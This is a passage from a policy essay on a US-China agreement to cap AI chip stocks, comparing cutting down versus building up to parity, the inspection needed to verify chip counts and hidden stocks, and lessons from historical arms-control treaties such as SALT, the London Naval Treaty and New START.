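Parity at a high level does not remove these temptations. With 10 million chips each, either state can finish a breakout before the other responds, so each has reason to move first if it suspects that the other is about to. Forethought describes this fear as one of the main ways a pause could become unstable. With 1 million chips each, a state that suspects cheating has 289 days in the example, so it can send inspectors or demand an explanation before it has to act. Low parity seems clearly better than either alternative on this point, provided both states declare their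 stocks accurately.

Inequality also affects how much each state values an agreement. In the main example, Gan assumes that each state would get half of the control over advanced AI after an open race. If the leading state would get 55% instead, the agreement lasts until month 10.8 rather than month 18.9, and if it would get 60%, only until month 2.9. The lagging state has a stronger reason to cheat because it gains less from a deal that preserves its smaller share, while a successful breakout would still give it everything.

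Gan keeps this effect separate from the number of chips, but in practice a state with more chips would probably expect a larger share. A wide gap in chips would then make the lagging state slower to catch up but more eager to try. If the leading state's share is 55%, an agreement works at the baseline price only if catching up takes at least 8.9 months. With 10 million chips against 1 million, it takes about 8.6 months, so the agreement can't start. If leveling down to 1 million each made the shares equal, the minimum would fall to 6.9 months and the agreement could start. The shares might not become fully equal, though, because the leading state would still be six months ahead in capability.

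A serious argument for unequal research capacity is still that it limits the damage if the lagging state cheats undetected. In Gan's main example, a lagging state that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If the lagging state had the leader's research capacity, it would finish around month 20 under the same equations, long before the restart.

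In Forethought's essay, Davidson also worries about who would win if the agreement failed. Under Plan A, China would nearly match the United States in compute and catch up in algorithms, and it already has an industrial advantage. Davidson thinks China could well end up dominant and that this would probably lead to a single global dictator. Davidson still believes Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance, but would prefer a version that keeps the balance between the two countries closer to what it is now.

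Leveling down would partly meet this concern if American companies and their suppliers could still produce far more chips than China. At the 2025 rate of about 13 million new chips a year, a leading state that took the whole output could double a stock of 1 million in about a month and a stock of 10 million in about nine months. A low common level would therefore let the United States regain its lead quickly if the agreement failed. But China would see that production capacity as a way for the United States to break out, and would probably want limits on it before accepting parity at that level.

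## What inspectors must check on each route

Neither state can rely on a common level of chips unless it can check how many the other holds. With a cut, inspectors do most of their work at the start, when they have to find out how many chips each state really has, while a buildup requires them to keep checking for years as new chips arrive. The table compares these tasks in the worked example, where the leading state starts with 10 million H100-equivalents, the lagging state starts with 1 million, and chips are assumed to last five years.

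| Task | Cut to 1 million each | Buildup to 10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Count existing chips | Essential in both states before removals begin | Necessary, but early mistakes matter less as stocks grow |
| Confirm removals | 9 million chips, all in the leading state | None |
| Look for chips held back | Mainly once, at the start | At the start, and again if new chips go missing |
| Track new chips | About 400,000 replacements a year | 9 million additions in 3.3 years, then about 4 million replacements a year |
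| Stop at the ceiling | Both states are there when removals end | Inspectors have to halt a stock that doubles every year |
| Monitor how chips are used | 2 million chips | 20 million chips |

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect current methods to be good enough for monitored chips and new ones, though their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. They think undeclared chips are the most likely point of failure.

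### Counting existing chips

A basic chip count needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which each state lists its data centers and the chips in them, and foreign inspectors visit to check a random sample against the list. Cameras can then monitor the chips between visits.

Sampling is a good way to find declared chips that are missing. If 1% of them were missing, checking 300 at random would find at least one gap about 95% of the time, however many chips were declared. But a state that faces a cut has a reason to declare fewer chips than it has. Suppose the leading state has 10 million chips and declares 9.5 million. It can scrap 8.5 million in front of inspectors and still have 1.5 million, which is 50% more than the treaty allows, and no sample of the declared chips would reveal the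 excess.

Inspectors would therefore have to compare the lists with production and sales records, which are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the total.

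Chips might eventually report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away. A tamper-proof module attached to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install, but inspectors would first have to find the chips.

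The prospect of a cut also encourages governments to hide chips while they negotiate. A state that expects permission to build up has less to gain from hiding chips, because it will soon be able to buy more of them openly.

### Confirming removals and controlling additions

Once the inventory is accurate, confirming a cut is mostly repetitive work. Inspectors match each chip to the register and watch its destruction. Scrapping 9 million chips in a year means checking about 25,000 a day. This is a large workload, but it ends once the chips are destroyed.

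Koopmanschap and Barten consider switching chips off a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Switching them off takes less work at first but more later, because inspectors have to keep confirming that the chips stay off. Chips in storage need seals and cameras for as long as they exist, much like weapons monitored under arms treaties.

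In a buildup, inspectors must follow every new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a data center. This is easier because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work today, partly because governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. They also think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for the next few years. That could change if dangerous AI came to need much less computing power, since simpler factories might then be enough.

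The same loss rate means more missing chips under a high ceiling. If 1% of new chips escaped tracking, about 4,000 a year would disappear while the two states maintained 1 million chips each, and about 40,000 a year at 10 million each. Another 90,000 would disappear during the buildup.

Under the 2025 draft agreement, states would update their chip registers every 90 days, and a lagging state could pass the ceiling between updates. A stock that doubles every year grows by 19% in that time, so a register could show just under 10 million chips at one update and almost 11.9 million at the next. Inspectors would therefore have to approve shipments individually as the state approached the ceiling. Once it reached the ceiling, they could release each new chip only after seeing an old one destroyed.

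This works best with imports, because the exporting country can hold back a shipment. If the lagging state makes its own chips, inspectors can report that it has passed the ceiling but can't stop the factory. By then its breakout time is 29 days, so any response to the report would have to be very quick.

### What 100,000 hidden chips change

If one state secretly keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents beyond its permitted stock and uses all its chips for a breakout, the effect depends on the ceiling.

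| Ceiling for each state | Hidden chips as a share of the ceiling | Breakout time without them | Breakout time with them | Hidden chips needed to bring breakout down to 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 289 days | 263 days | 2.2 million |
| 3 million | 3.3% | 96 days | 93 days | 215,000 |
| 10 million | 1% | 28.9 days | 28.6 days | None (already below 90) |

The same hidden stock shortens the warning time by 26 days at the lowest ceiling and by about seven hours at the highest. Inspectors therefore need a more accurate count at a low ceiling if the two states are to be equal.

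However, a low ceiling leaves more room for error. At 1 million chips each, the other side still has its 90 days to detect and respond unless the cheater has hidden more than twice its permitted stock. Levels closer to the threshold require a more accurate count, and the compromise at 3 million requires the most accurate, because 215,000 hidden chips would use up its entire margin.

If each side has 10 million chips, even a perfect count of them would leave too little time to detect and respond to a breakout by the other side. Faster detection helps much more than a better count. Catching a breakout one day sooner helps about as much as finding 360,000 hidden chips. If detection and response took 20 days instead of 90, a state could hide almost 4.5 million chips on top of its 10 million and the other side would still have enough time.

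A cheater might instead leave its declared chips alone and run the whole project on hidden ones. With 100,000 hidden chips, the forbidden run would take almost eight years. But if better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third each year, a project that waited two years to start the run could finish within three years of the signing. The ceiling doesn't affect that timetable, so both routes need some way to slow algorithmic progress and inspectors who keep looking for hidden chips.

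Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should ideally make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. In the example, this means a state with 10 million chips could use no more than 100,000 of them without getting caught, and a state with 1 million could use no more than 10,000. That standard seems stricter than necessary at the low ceiling, where a tenfold delay would already stretch the run to almost eight years.

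### How many chips could stay hidden

Satellites can find large AI data centers fairly reliably. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated search of satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed the smaller ones. The sample was limited, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But if a state conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

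Scher and Thiergart expect more from tracking chips through the supply chain, supported by intelligence work, interviews and whistleblower protection, than from looking for the buildings that house them. Chips are easy to mistake for other computers from a distance, and several small sites may be able to train a model together.

Plan A is more optimistic about the total. Astral Codex Ten reports its estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and a summary by Rodriguez and Cox says that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare. Plan A also estimates that if China began a competent effort a year before the agreement, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. These are forecasts, and they assume that the United States carries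 out its part of the plan well.

With today's 20.2 million chips, the interval means about 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips. In Plan A, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the same percentages mean 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project later. That would exceed the entire stock permitted under a ceiling of 1 million. Both states therefore have good reason to count their chips early, while 1% of the total is still a fairly small number.

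Smuggled chips could make the present total larger. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 chips were smuggled through 2025, more than twice the upper end of the interval for today's stock. Many of these chips may be in ordinary data centers that China would declare. If China hid all of them and kept a permitted stock of 1 million, its breakout would take 174 days, which still leaves time to respond.

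Astral Codex Ten reports that a project using the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. In the online discussion of Plan A, a reader asked why it would take so long if an open race would cause one in about a year. The AI Futures Project answered that the hidden project in this part of its scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while roughly 100 million are used for AI research elsewhere.

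The square-root relationship in Gan's model gives a rough check on the estimate of a decade. With a 200th of the chips, research would be about 14 times slower, so a year's work would take 14 years. With the median of 1.5 million hidden chips it would take about eight years, and with 2.8 million about six. These figures leave out the help a hidden project would get from published research and the chips it would lose to wear. Still, a decade looks optimistic if the diversion goes well.

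### Hidden projects when chips are scarce

The AI Futures Project was unsure how much weight to give its own argument that hidden projects matter more when declared stocks are small. One member imagined the year 2040, long after governments had dismantled the factories. In that future, negotiations over how to restart AI development were making no progress, while a secret project with 100,000 chips had improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and was a few years from automating AI research. The member didn't think this clearly made dismantling worse than Plan A, and the AI Futures Project said its members had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing the scenario.

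The reader who had proposed dismantling the industry was less worried. This reader thought spies had a better than 70% chance of discovering the project, and that governments that had just blown up their own chipmaking machines would probably bomb it. Any robots and factories the project built to gain military power would also stand out. Another participant objected that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. More fearful governments would agree to a lower limit on AI, but each could still gain an advantage by going a little above it.

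Wear would also shrink a hidden project's stock of chips. A project that hid 100,000 chips in 2030 and couldn't replace them might have few working ones left by 2040. Tracking production therefore matters after a cut too, because it stops hidden projects from replacing worn-out chips.

Wear alone would not make hidden chips harmless. If a fifth of them fail each year while better algorithms make the rest three times as useful, the project's effective capacity grows 2.4-fold a year. It shrinks only if algorithms improve by less than 25% a year. A world with few chips gets safer over time if research slows almost to a stop. Otherwise, a chip count that was accurate enough at the signing may not be a few years later.

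### Checking what the remaining chips do

Inspectors can rule out a forbidden run without identifying everything that runs on a chip. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center records how it uses its chips, and inspectors verify enough of the record to show that the unverified time is too short for such a run.

The share of chip work that inspectors must account for depends heavily on the ceiling. In the worked example, 1 million chips perform about 1.26 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, so the forbidden run would use 79% of their time. Inspectors could rule it out by accounting for just over a fifth of the year's work. With 10 million chips, the run needs 8% of their time, and inspectors have to account for more than 92%. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the requirements would rise to about 74% and 97%. They would also rise if a cheater spread the run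 over several years.

Plan A's target is higher than any of these figures. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion quotes it as 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of the compute, and complains that the plan has no comparable numbers for work that a state disguises as something permitted.

Inspectors could confirm the records by rerunning some of the work in a data center that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart think such a facility would be very hard to set up. They are more hopeful about restricting the connections between chips, as in the conversion method described earlier. Inspectors might allow fast communication within groups of 128 chips but very little between groups. This would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

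Speed of detection matters as much as coverage. A quarterly audit could catch a 289-day run while most of the work remained, but a 29-day run might be over before the auditors arrived. If each side has 10 million chips, inspectors need equipment that raises an alarm within hours or days, and the other government must be ready to act on it.

Much of that equipment doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), an Oxford report, concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but that verifying rules on how data centers develop and run AI would need new, specialized hardware. Such rules could be verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The report assumes unfavorable technical and political conditions in reaching this conclusion. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think most of the methods they review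 need years of development, and that proving the absence of a large training run looks difficult.

Koopmanschap and Barten sound more confident mainly because they let inspectors shut a facility down when doubts remain. Such shutdowns are probably easier to accept at a low ceiling. After a buildup to 10 million chips each, more businesses would depend on the data centers, and governments would hesitate longer before closing them over an ambiguous reading.

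These methods are designed for data centers, not for smaller devices. Harack expects severe political resistance to detailed inspection of AI in weapons. A treaty could exempt the weapons themselves on either route, but exempting military data centers would be dangerous because their chips are as useful for a breakout as those in commercial data centers.

### Who bears the burden

If inspectors go where the chips are, most inspections will take place in the United States. Before the agreement in Plan A, the United States has 80% of the world's chips and China has 8%, so inspectors would have ten times as many chips to check in the United States as in China.

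A cut adds to the imbalance at first, because inspectors have to verify the removal of 9 million chips, all of them American. Companies such as Google would have to admit foreign inspectors while giving up most of their hardware, and they would worry about protecting their models and designs. Once the cut is complete, inspectors have 1 million chips to monitor in each country. Under a buildup, they still have 10 million American chips to monitor, and the number in China grows from 1 million to 10 million. The total is then 20 million, ten times as many as after a cut.

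The direct cost seems manageable. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and make up perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data center. For the $280 billion of chips that the lagging state would add, that is $280 million to $2.8 billion, and somewhat more with buildings included. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring can determine whether an agreement is possible at all, but the main drawback here is probably the loss of secrecy.

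China would have fewer chips to declare, but its count would be harder to verify because smuggled chips have unreliable sales records. American officials would suspect hidden stocks even if every declared data center passed inspection. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, but these may work less well in China, where talking to foreign inspectors could be risky. This suspicion would matter more after a cut to 1 million chips. The United States might reasonably ask China for wider access to its sites than its declared chip count alone would justify.

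Keeping the gap would require the least inspection. Scher and Thiergart note that strong export controls and very good protection for American models might let the U.S. government control frontier AI through domestic law alone, at least for a while. The United States could then avoid opening its data centers to Chinese inspectors, but China would have no way to check whether an American promise to slow down was real.

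## Treaties that let the weaker side build up

Several arms control treaties have let a state that was behind in warships, missiles or tanks build up to an agreed level. They show how often the weaker side used its allowance, and whether the allowance helped persuade it to sign. The most detailed records come from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, because American officials weighed leveling up against leveling down and recorded their reasons.

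### The unequal freeze of 1972

Most of the leveling up happened before any treaty. The United States had a decisive nuclear lead during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the Soviet Union spent the next decade closing it. According to the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, the Nixon administration agreed to talks because the Soviet Union had reached parity, meaning either side could absorb a first strike and still retaliate.

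In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement limiting launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) explains that neither side could start new silos, and that either could add submarine tubes only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The table compares the agreement's limits with what each side had in November 1978, using data signed by both governments and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

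| Launchers | 1972 | Limit | 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American silos | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| American submarine tubes | 656 | 710 | 656 |
| Soviet silos | 1,618 | 1,618 | 1,398 |
| Soviet submarine tubes | 740 | 950 | 950 |

The Soviet Union used its whole submarine allowance. It had 210 more submarine launch tubes than in 1972 and 220 fewer silos, so its total number of launchers hardly changed, but it had replaced old launchers with modern ones that were harder to find. The United States used none of its allowance.

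The United States accepted lower limits because the agreement left out the weapons in which it led. The United States had far more heavy bombers, more accurate missiles, and MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The OSD Historical Office describes the higher Soviet ceiling as a way to keep the two arsenals roughly equivalent. An AI treaty could similarly allow China more chips to compensate for their lower quality.

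The Soviet Union claimed the right to add submarines if America's NATO partners did, and the United States rejected the claim. China could raise a similar objection if a treaty counted chips on American soil but not those in Europe or Japan.

Each government used its own satellites and other remote sensors, without inspectors, to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide launchers. Mobile land-based missiles would have been hard to count this way, and the agreement left them out after the Soviet Union refused to ban them. The five-year agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep to the limits while they negotiated a replacement.

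### The Senate asks for equal numbers

The unequal figures were hard to defend in Washington. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favored large defense budgets, proposed making equal launcher numbers a goal of the next round. The administration backed Jackson to placate critics, according to a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The U.S. Congress (1972) approved the Interim Agreement that September and, through Jackson's amendment to the resolution, asked the president to seek a treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

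Negotiators had to take this seriously because the next agreement would be a treaty, which needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Nixon even let Jackson choose the general who would represent the military chiefs at the talks.

The amendment did not say how high the equal level should be. In the fall of 1972 a White House committee chaired by Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, considered three levels for the combined number of missile launchers and heavy bombers:

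| Common level | What it required | Kissinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500, the Soviet level | An American buildup | Easiest to negotiate, but Congress might not pay for it |
| 2,200, the American level | Soviet cuts | Good for the United States, but the Soviets would probably refuse |
| About 1,500 | Large cuts by both | Good for the strategic balance, but needed more study |

Kissinger had political doubts about the first two levels. The side that was behind might not want to pay for a buildup, and the side that was ahead might refuse to cut alone. The Pentagon later favored a level of 1,700, which, like many proposals on both sides, required little of the government proposing it. The Soviet Union would have scrapped several hundred launchers, while the United States would have finished its planned weapons and retired only some old ones.

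### Vladivostok and SALT II

In October 1974 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered Kissinger limits of 2,400 launchers and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. The difference was meant to offset British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger saw no military problem. The United States planned to have only 1,976, and reaching 2,200 would have meant keeping obsolete weapons or buying expensive new ones. But he advised President Ford to insist on equality because of the likely reaction at home.

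Brezhnev was willing to grant the United States a right to 2,400 if it agreed not to use it. Kissinger suggested a compromise in which, through 1983, the United States would stay at 2,200 and the Soviet Union would accept a lower limit on MIRVed missiles. The limits would become equal after that.

The leaders went further when they met at Vladivostok in November. They agreed on a combined total of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Their joint statement (White House, 1974) says that both sides "will be entitled" to the agreed number, so the United States won an equal right to weapons that it had no plans to build.

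Ford soon spoke of the entitlement as a duty. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), a reporter asked him whether the United States would stay under the ceiling or try to reach it. Ford answered that it would stay below, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling," and promised a budget aimed at that objective. He also argued that the agreement saved money, because an unlimited race would have forced the United States to spend much more.

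Both claims could be true. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to go beyond 2,400 without an agreement, so the ceiling probably did restrain something. But it restrained little of what either government already planned. Aviation Week (1974) wrote that both could do pretty much what they had contemplated. That seems to have been part of the appeal for Kissinger, who told Ford, according to a record of their conversation on Wikisource, that he wanted a ceiling "beyond which we wouldn't go anyway."

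President Carter proposed a lower ceiling in March 1977, but the Soviet government rejected it as inconsistent with the Vladivostok agreement. A high ceiling can be a first step toward cuts, as Ford hoped, but it also gives the side that prefers it grounds to reject them.

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) describes how the treaty would have lowered the common ceiling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. According to the signed data, the United States had 2,283 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,504. The United States was 117 below the original ceiling of 2,400, even counting old bombers in Air Force storage. To reach the lower ceiling, the United States would have had to give up 33 and the Soviet Union 254.

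Satellites remained the main way of checking compliance, but SALT II added rules to make verification easier. Once either side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it carried. The two governments also agreed not to encrypt the radio data from missile tests if doing so would impede verification. They exchanged figures on their own forces, although the United States did not rely on the Soviet figures.

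The treaty never took legal effect. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. Both governments observed the limits as a political commitment until May 1986, when President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and abandoned them. That November the United States exceeded the 1,320 sublimit, which also covered bombers with long-range cruise missiles, by equipping one more bomber to carry them.

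### More warheads on the same launchers

Long before then, competition had shifted from the number of launchers to what each could do. By November 1978 the United States had put MIRVs on 1,046 missiles while its number of silos and tubes stayed the same. The Soviet Union, which began later, had 704 missiles with MIRVs, and that number rose to 752 over the next seven and a half months.

James Schlesinger, the defense secretary under Nixon and Ford, had warned at a White House meeting before Vladivostok that equal numbers could provide balance, but that stability also required limits on warhead size and throw weight, the load a missile can carry. Soviet missiles were much larger than American ones. With MIRVs and better guidance, a few hundred of them might destroy most American silos in a surprise attack, even if both countries had the same number of launchers.

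Kissinger replied that American submarines and bombers would survive, so the Soviet Union would still have reason not to attack. This was a strong answer about deterrence as a whole, but Schlesinger had identified a weakness in parity, since equal forces can leave both sides with an incentive to strike first. Parity in chips has the same problem when the shared level is high enough for either side to finish a breakout before the other responds.

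The OSD Historical Office goes further and concludes that SALT made the arms race worse, because it capped launchers while allowing better ones. That probably blames the caps too much. The United States first deployed MIRVs in 1970, two years before the Interim Agreement, and both countries had military reasons to want them anyway. But once launchers were capped, putting more warheads on each became more attractive.

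The Senate also kept arguing about SALT II even though the treaty set equal numbers. In *The United States and SALT*, a 1979 program in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, one speaker praises the treaty for setting equal ceilings for the first time, and another says it fails the standard of the Jackson amendment. The critics were focused on what the launchers carried rather than how many there were.

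### American cruisers after 1930

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is a clearer example of a state using its right to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, and a 1927 conference in Geneva failed largely because Britain and the United States could not agree on a cruiser limit. Britain had about 50 cruisers. In the spring of 1930 the United States had ten modern light cruisers and two new heavy ones, with more under construction.

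The treaty allowed the United States 323,500 tons of cruisers and Britain 339,000. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers, which carried larger guns than light ones, against 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. If it chose light cruisers in place of its last three heavy ones, it could match Britain's total tonnage.

Japan objected to the American heavy cruisers, so the treaty allowed the United States all 18 but delayed the last three. The United States could not complete the 16th before 1936, the 17th before 1937 or the 18th before 1938. Until 1936, Japan would therefore have 12 heavy cruisers to America's 15, a better ratio than the treaty gave it in the long run.

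At first the United States built slowly, because money was scarce in the Depression and President Hoover wanted to save it. Building sped up under Franklin Roosevelt, who used public works funds for warships in 1933. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which made the limits set by the Washington and London treaties a legal target by authorizing a navy of that size. The 16th heavy cruiser entered service in 1936, the 17th in 1937 and the last in 1939.

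By then the treaty had expired. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, walked out of a new naval conference in January 1936, and let the London limits lapse at the end of that year. While the limits lasted, governments told each other the size and dates of new ships, but no foreign inspector measured the ships.

Japan also looked for ways around the limits. It had used up its heavy cruiser allowance, so it built the Mogami class of light cruisers with 15 guns each and designed them to take heavier guns later. The United States responded with its own 15-gun light cruisers. After the treaty expired, Japan fitted the heavier guns, which turned its legal light cruisers into additional heavy cruisers.

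### Germany's share of British tonnage

In June 1935, five years after the London treaty, Britain agreed that Germany, a state it had reason to fear, could build a fleet up to 35% of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's, or about 420,000 tons at the time. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to six old battleships, six light cruisers and some smaller ships, and had banned submarines, but Hitler was already breaking these limits.

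Under a separate rule for submarines, Germany could in principle match Britain's tonnage but promised to stay at 45% unless it decided circumstances required more. Britain hoped to avoid a repeat of the naval race before the First World War, and a German fleet limited to 35% would have been no match for the Royal Navy.

A percentage limit rises when the stronger side builds. With Germany limited to 35 percent of Britain's tonnage, it could add 35,000 tons if Britain added 100,000 to meet a threat from Japan. The American proposals to keep China's compute at a fixed fraction of America's have the same weakness.

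When war began in September 1939, Germany had 57 submarines, about as many as Britain. Its surface fleet was still far below its limit, with two modern battleships and three smaller "pocket battleships" against 15 British battleships and battlecruisers. Its shipyards had not had enough time to build more. A further agreement in 1937 provided for exchanges of information about new ships but not for inspections, and Germany gave false figures. It declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons when it was actually over 41,000.

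In December 1938 Germany claimed its right to submarine parity, and in April 1939 Hitler denounced the whole agreement. Britain's concession had secured Germany's signature, but Germany had given up little by signing. It was still below most of the limits, so for four years it could build about as fast as its yards allowed without openly violating the agreement.

A generous chip ceiling would raise the same difficulty. Under a common ceiling of 10 million chips, the lagging state in the worked example could double its stock every year for 3.3 years before reaching the limit. During that time, its compliance would not show whether it intends to stop at the ceiling. Its behavior toward inspectors would be much better evidence, but the 1935 agreement did not provide for inspectors.

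### Arming the weaker side in Bosnia

The peace settlement in Bosnia involved cutting one side's weapons and building up the other's. When the war ended in 1995, the Bosnian Serbs had most of the heavy weapons, many of them from the old Yugoslav army. Their opponents, the Bosniaks and Croats, had formed a federation with more people but far fewer tanks.

The Florence agreement of June 1996 limited five kinds of weapons for Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro), Croatia and Bosnia in a ratio of 5 to 2 to 2, roughly in line with their populations. Within Bosnia, the Federation could have twice as many weapons as the Serb republic, with limits of 273 tanks to 137 and 1,000 artillery pieces to 500. These limits reversed the Serb republic's earlier advantage instead of making the two sides equal.

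Meanwhile the United States led Train and Equip, a program that armed and trained the Federation. It supplied 45 tanks, 80 armored personnel carriers and 15 helicopters, and an American contractor did the training. Several Muslim countries provided money or weapons. Before deliveries began, the Federation had to pass a law combining its Bosniak and Croat forces, and Iranian fighters had to leave. An outside supplier could therefore ask for political concessions in return for each stage of the buildup.

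Verification was much stricter than under the naval treaties. The parties exchanged data and inspected each other's bases with help from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, using methods borrowed from the CFE Treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The Bosnian Serbs at first used exemptions to avoid destroying many weapons, but gave way under international pressure. By the end of 1997 the parties had destroyed nearly 6,600 heavy weapons.

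The limits have lasted. Bosnia's rival armies merged in 2006, and the parties took over responsibility for the inspections from the OSCE at the end of 2014. It is hard to know how much the military balance helped keep the peace, because tens of thousands of NATO-led troops arrived at the start and would have stopped any serious attack. The case shows that leveling up and cutting can work together when an outside power can enforce both, but no outside power can do that for the United States and China.

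### New START and Russia's empty allowance

The New START treaty of 2010 let each side deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying up to 1,550 warheads. It also set a limit of 800 that included launchers and bombers that were not deployed. In the first data exchange, in February 2011, the United States had 882 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia had 521. The treaty therefore required the United States to reduce its deployed force but allowed Russia to add 179 missiles and bombers.

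Russia added hardly any. It had 527 when the limits took full effect in February 2018 and 540 in September 2022, the last time it exchanged data. The United States, which had to make cuts, had 659.

Russia's warhead count followed a different pattern. It started at 1,537 and rose to 1,796 in 2016, which was legal because the limit did not yet apply. It fell to 1,444 by the deadline, but in September 2022 Russia reported 1,549, one below the limit. Small differences are unreliable because each bomber counted as a single warhead however many it could carry. Even so, by putting more warheads on each missile, Russia stayed near the warhead limit with far fewer missiles than the treaty allowed. It averaged almost three warheads per deployed missile or bomber, compared with just over two for the United States.

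The treaty gave each side up to 18 inspections a year, two data exchanges and thousands of notifications about movements. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement.

Russia also worked on weapons that the treaty's negotiators had not foreseen. A month after the limits took effect, President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, neither of which counted toward the 700.

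### When ceilings become targets

The treaties that allowed a buildup had quite different results, even for the same country in the same treaty.

| Treaty and weapon | Side below the limit | At the start | Limit | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London 1930, heavy cruisers | United States | 2 | 18 | 18 in 1939 |
| SALT I, submarine tubes | Soviet Union | 740 | 950 | 950 in 1978 |
| SALT I, submarine tubes | United States | 656 | 710 | 656 in 1978 |
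| Vladivostok, launchers and bombers | United States | about 2,200 | 2,400 | 2,283 in 1979, including stored bombers |
| New START, deployed missiles and bombers | Russia | 521 | 700 | 540 in 2022 |
| New START, deployed warheads | Russia | 1,537 | 1,550 | 1,549 in 2022 |

Whether a state builds up to a treaty's ceiling seems to depend mainly on whether it already wanted the weapon and could pay for it. The US Navy had wanted more cruisers since the 1920s, and the Soviet Union had already begun a large submarine program. By contrast, the United States of the 1970s had no use for 2,400 launchers, and Russia could fit the warheads it wanted on fewer missiles. A ceiling creates little demand by itself, but it can help people who already want to build, as it helped the supporters of the Vinson-Trammell Act.

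Chips would probably be more like cruisers than like American launchers in the 1970s, and the pressure to build would be stronger. Kissinger worried that Congress would not pay for missiles that sat in silos. Chips earn money, so companies would pay for most of them, and if the Chinese government wanted to leave its allowance unused, it might have to hold its own companies back. Beijing has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips, which shows some willingness to do this, but it did so to protect Chinese chipmakers and would presumably let them fill the allowance as soon as they could.

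### What an equal right can buy

In these cases, the state that demanded equality often did not intend to build up to the equal limit soon, or at all. The United States would have refused SALT II without an equal ceiling, even though Kissinger saw no military value in the extra launchers. If China's leaders would likewise object to a treaty that ranks their country second, a right to parity might matter to them even before they can build up to it.

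The leading state could then grant the right but delay its use, as in the London treaty's dates for heavy cruisers and Kissinger's compromise before Vladivostok. In the worked example, a treaty might entitle the lagging state to 10 million chips eventually but hold it to 3 million for the first several years. With 3 million, it would need 96 days to break out, slightly more than the 90 days the leading state needs to detect and respond. The limit could rise once inspectors had cut those 90 days to, say, 20. If the leading state kept 10 million chips in the meantime, it could still break out in 29 days, so the lagging state would have to accept that risk or ask for a partial cut in return.

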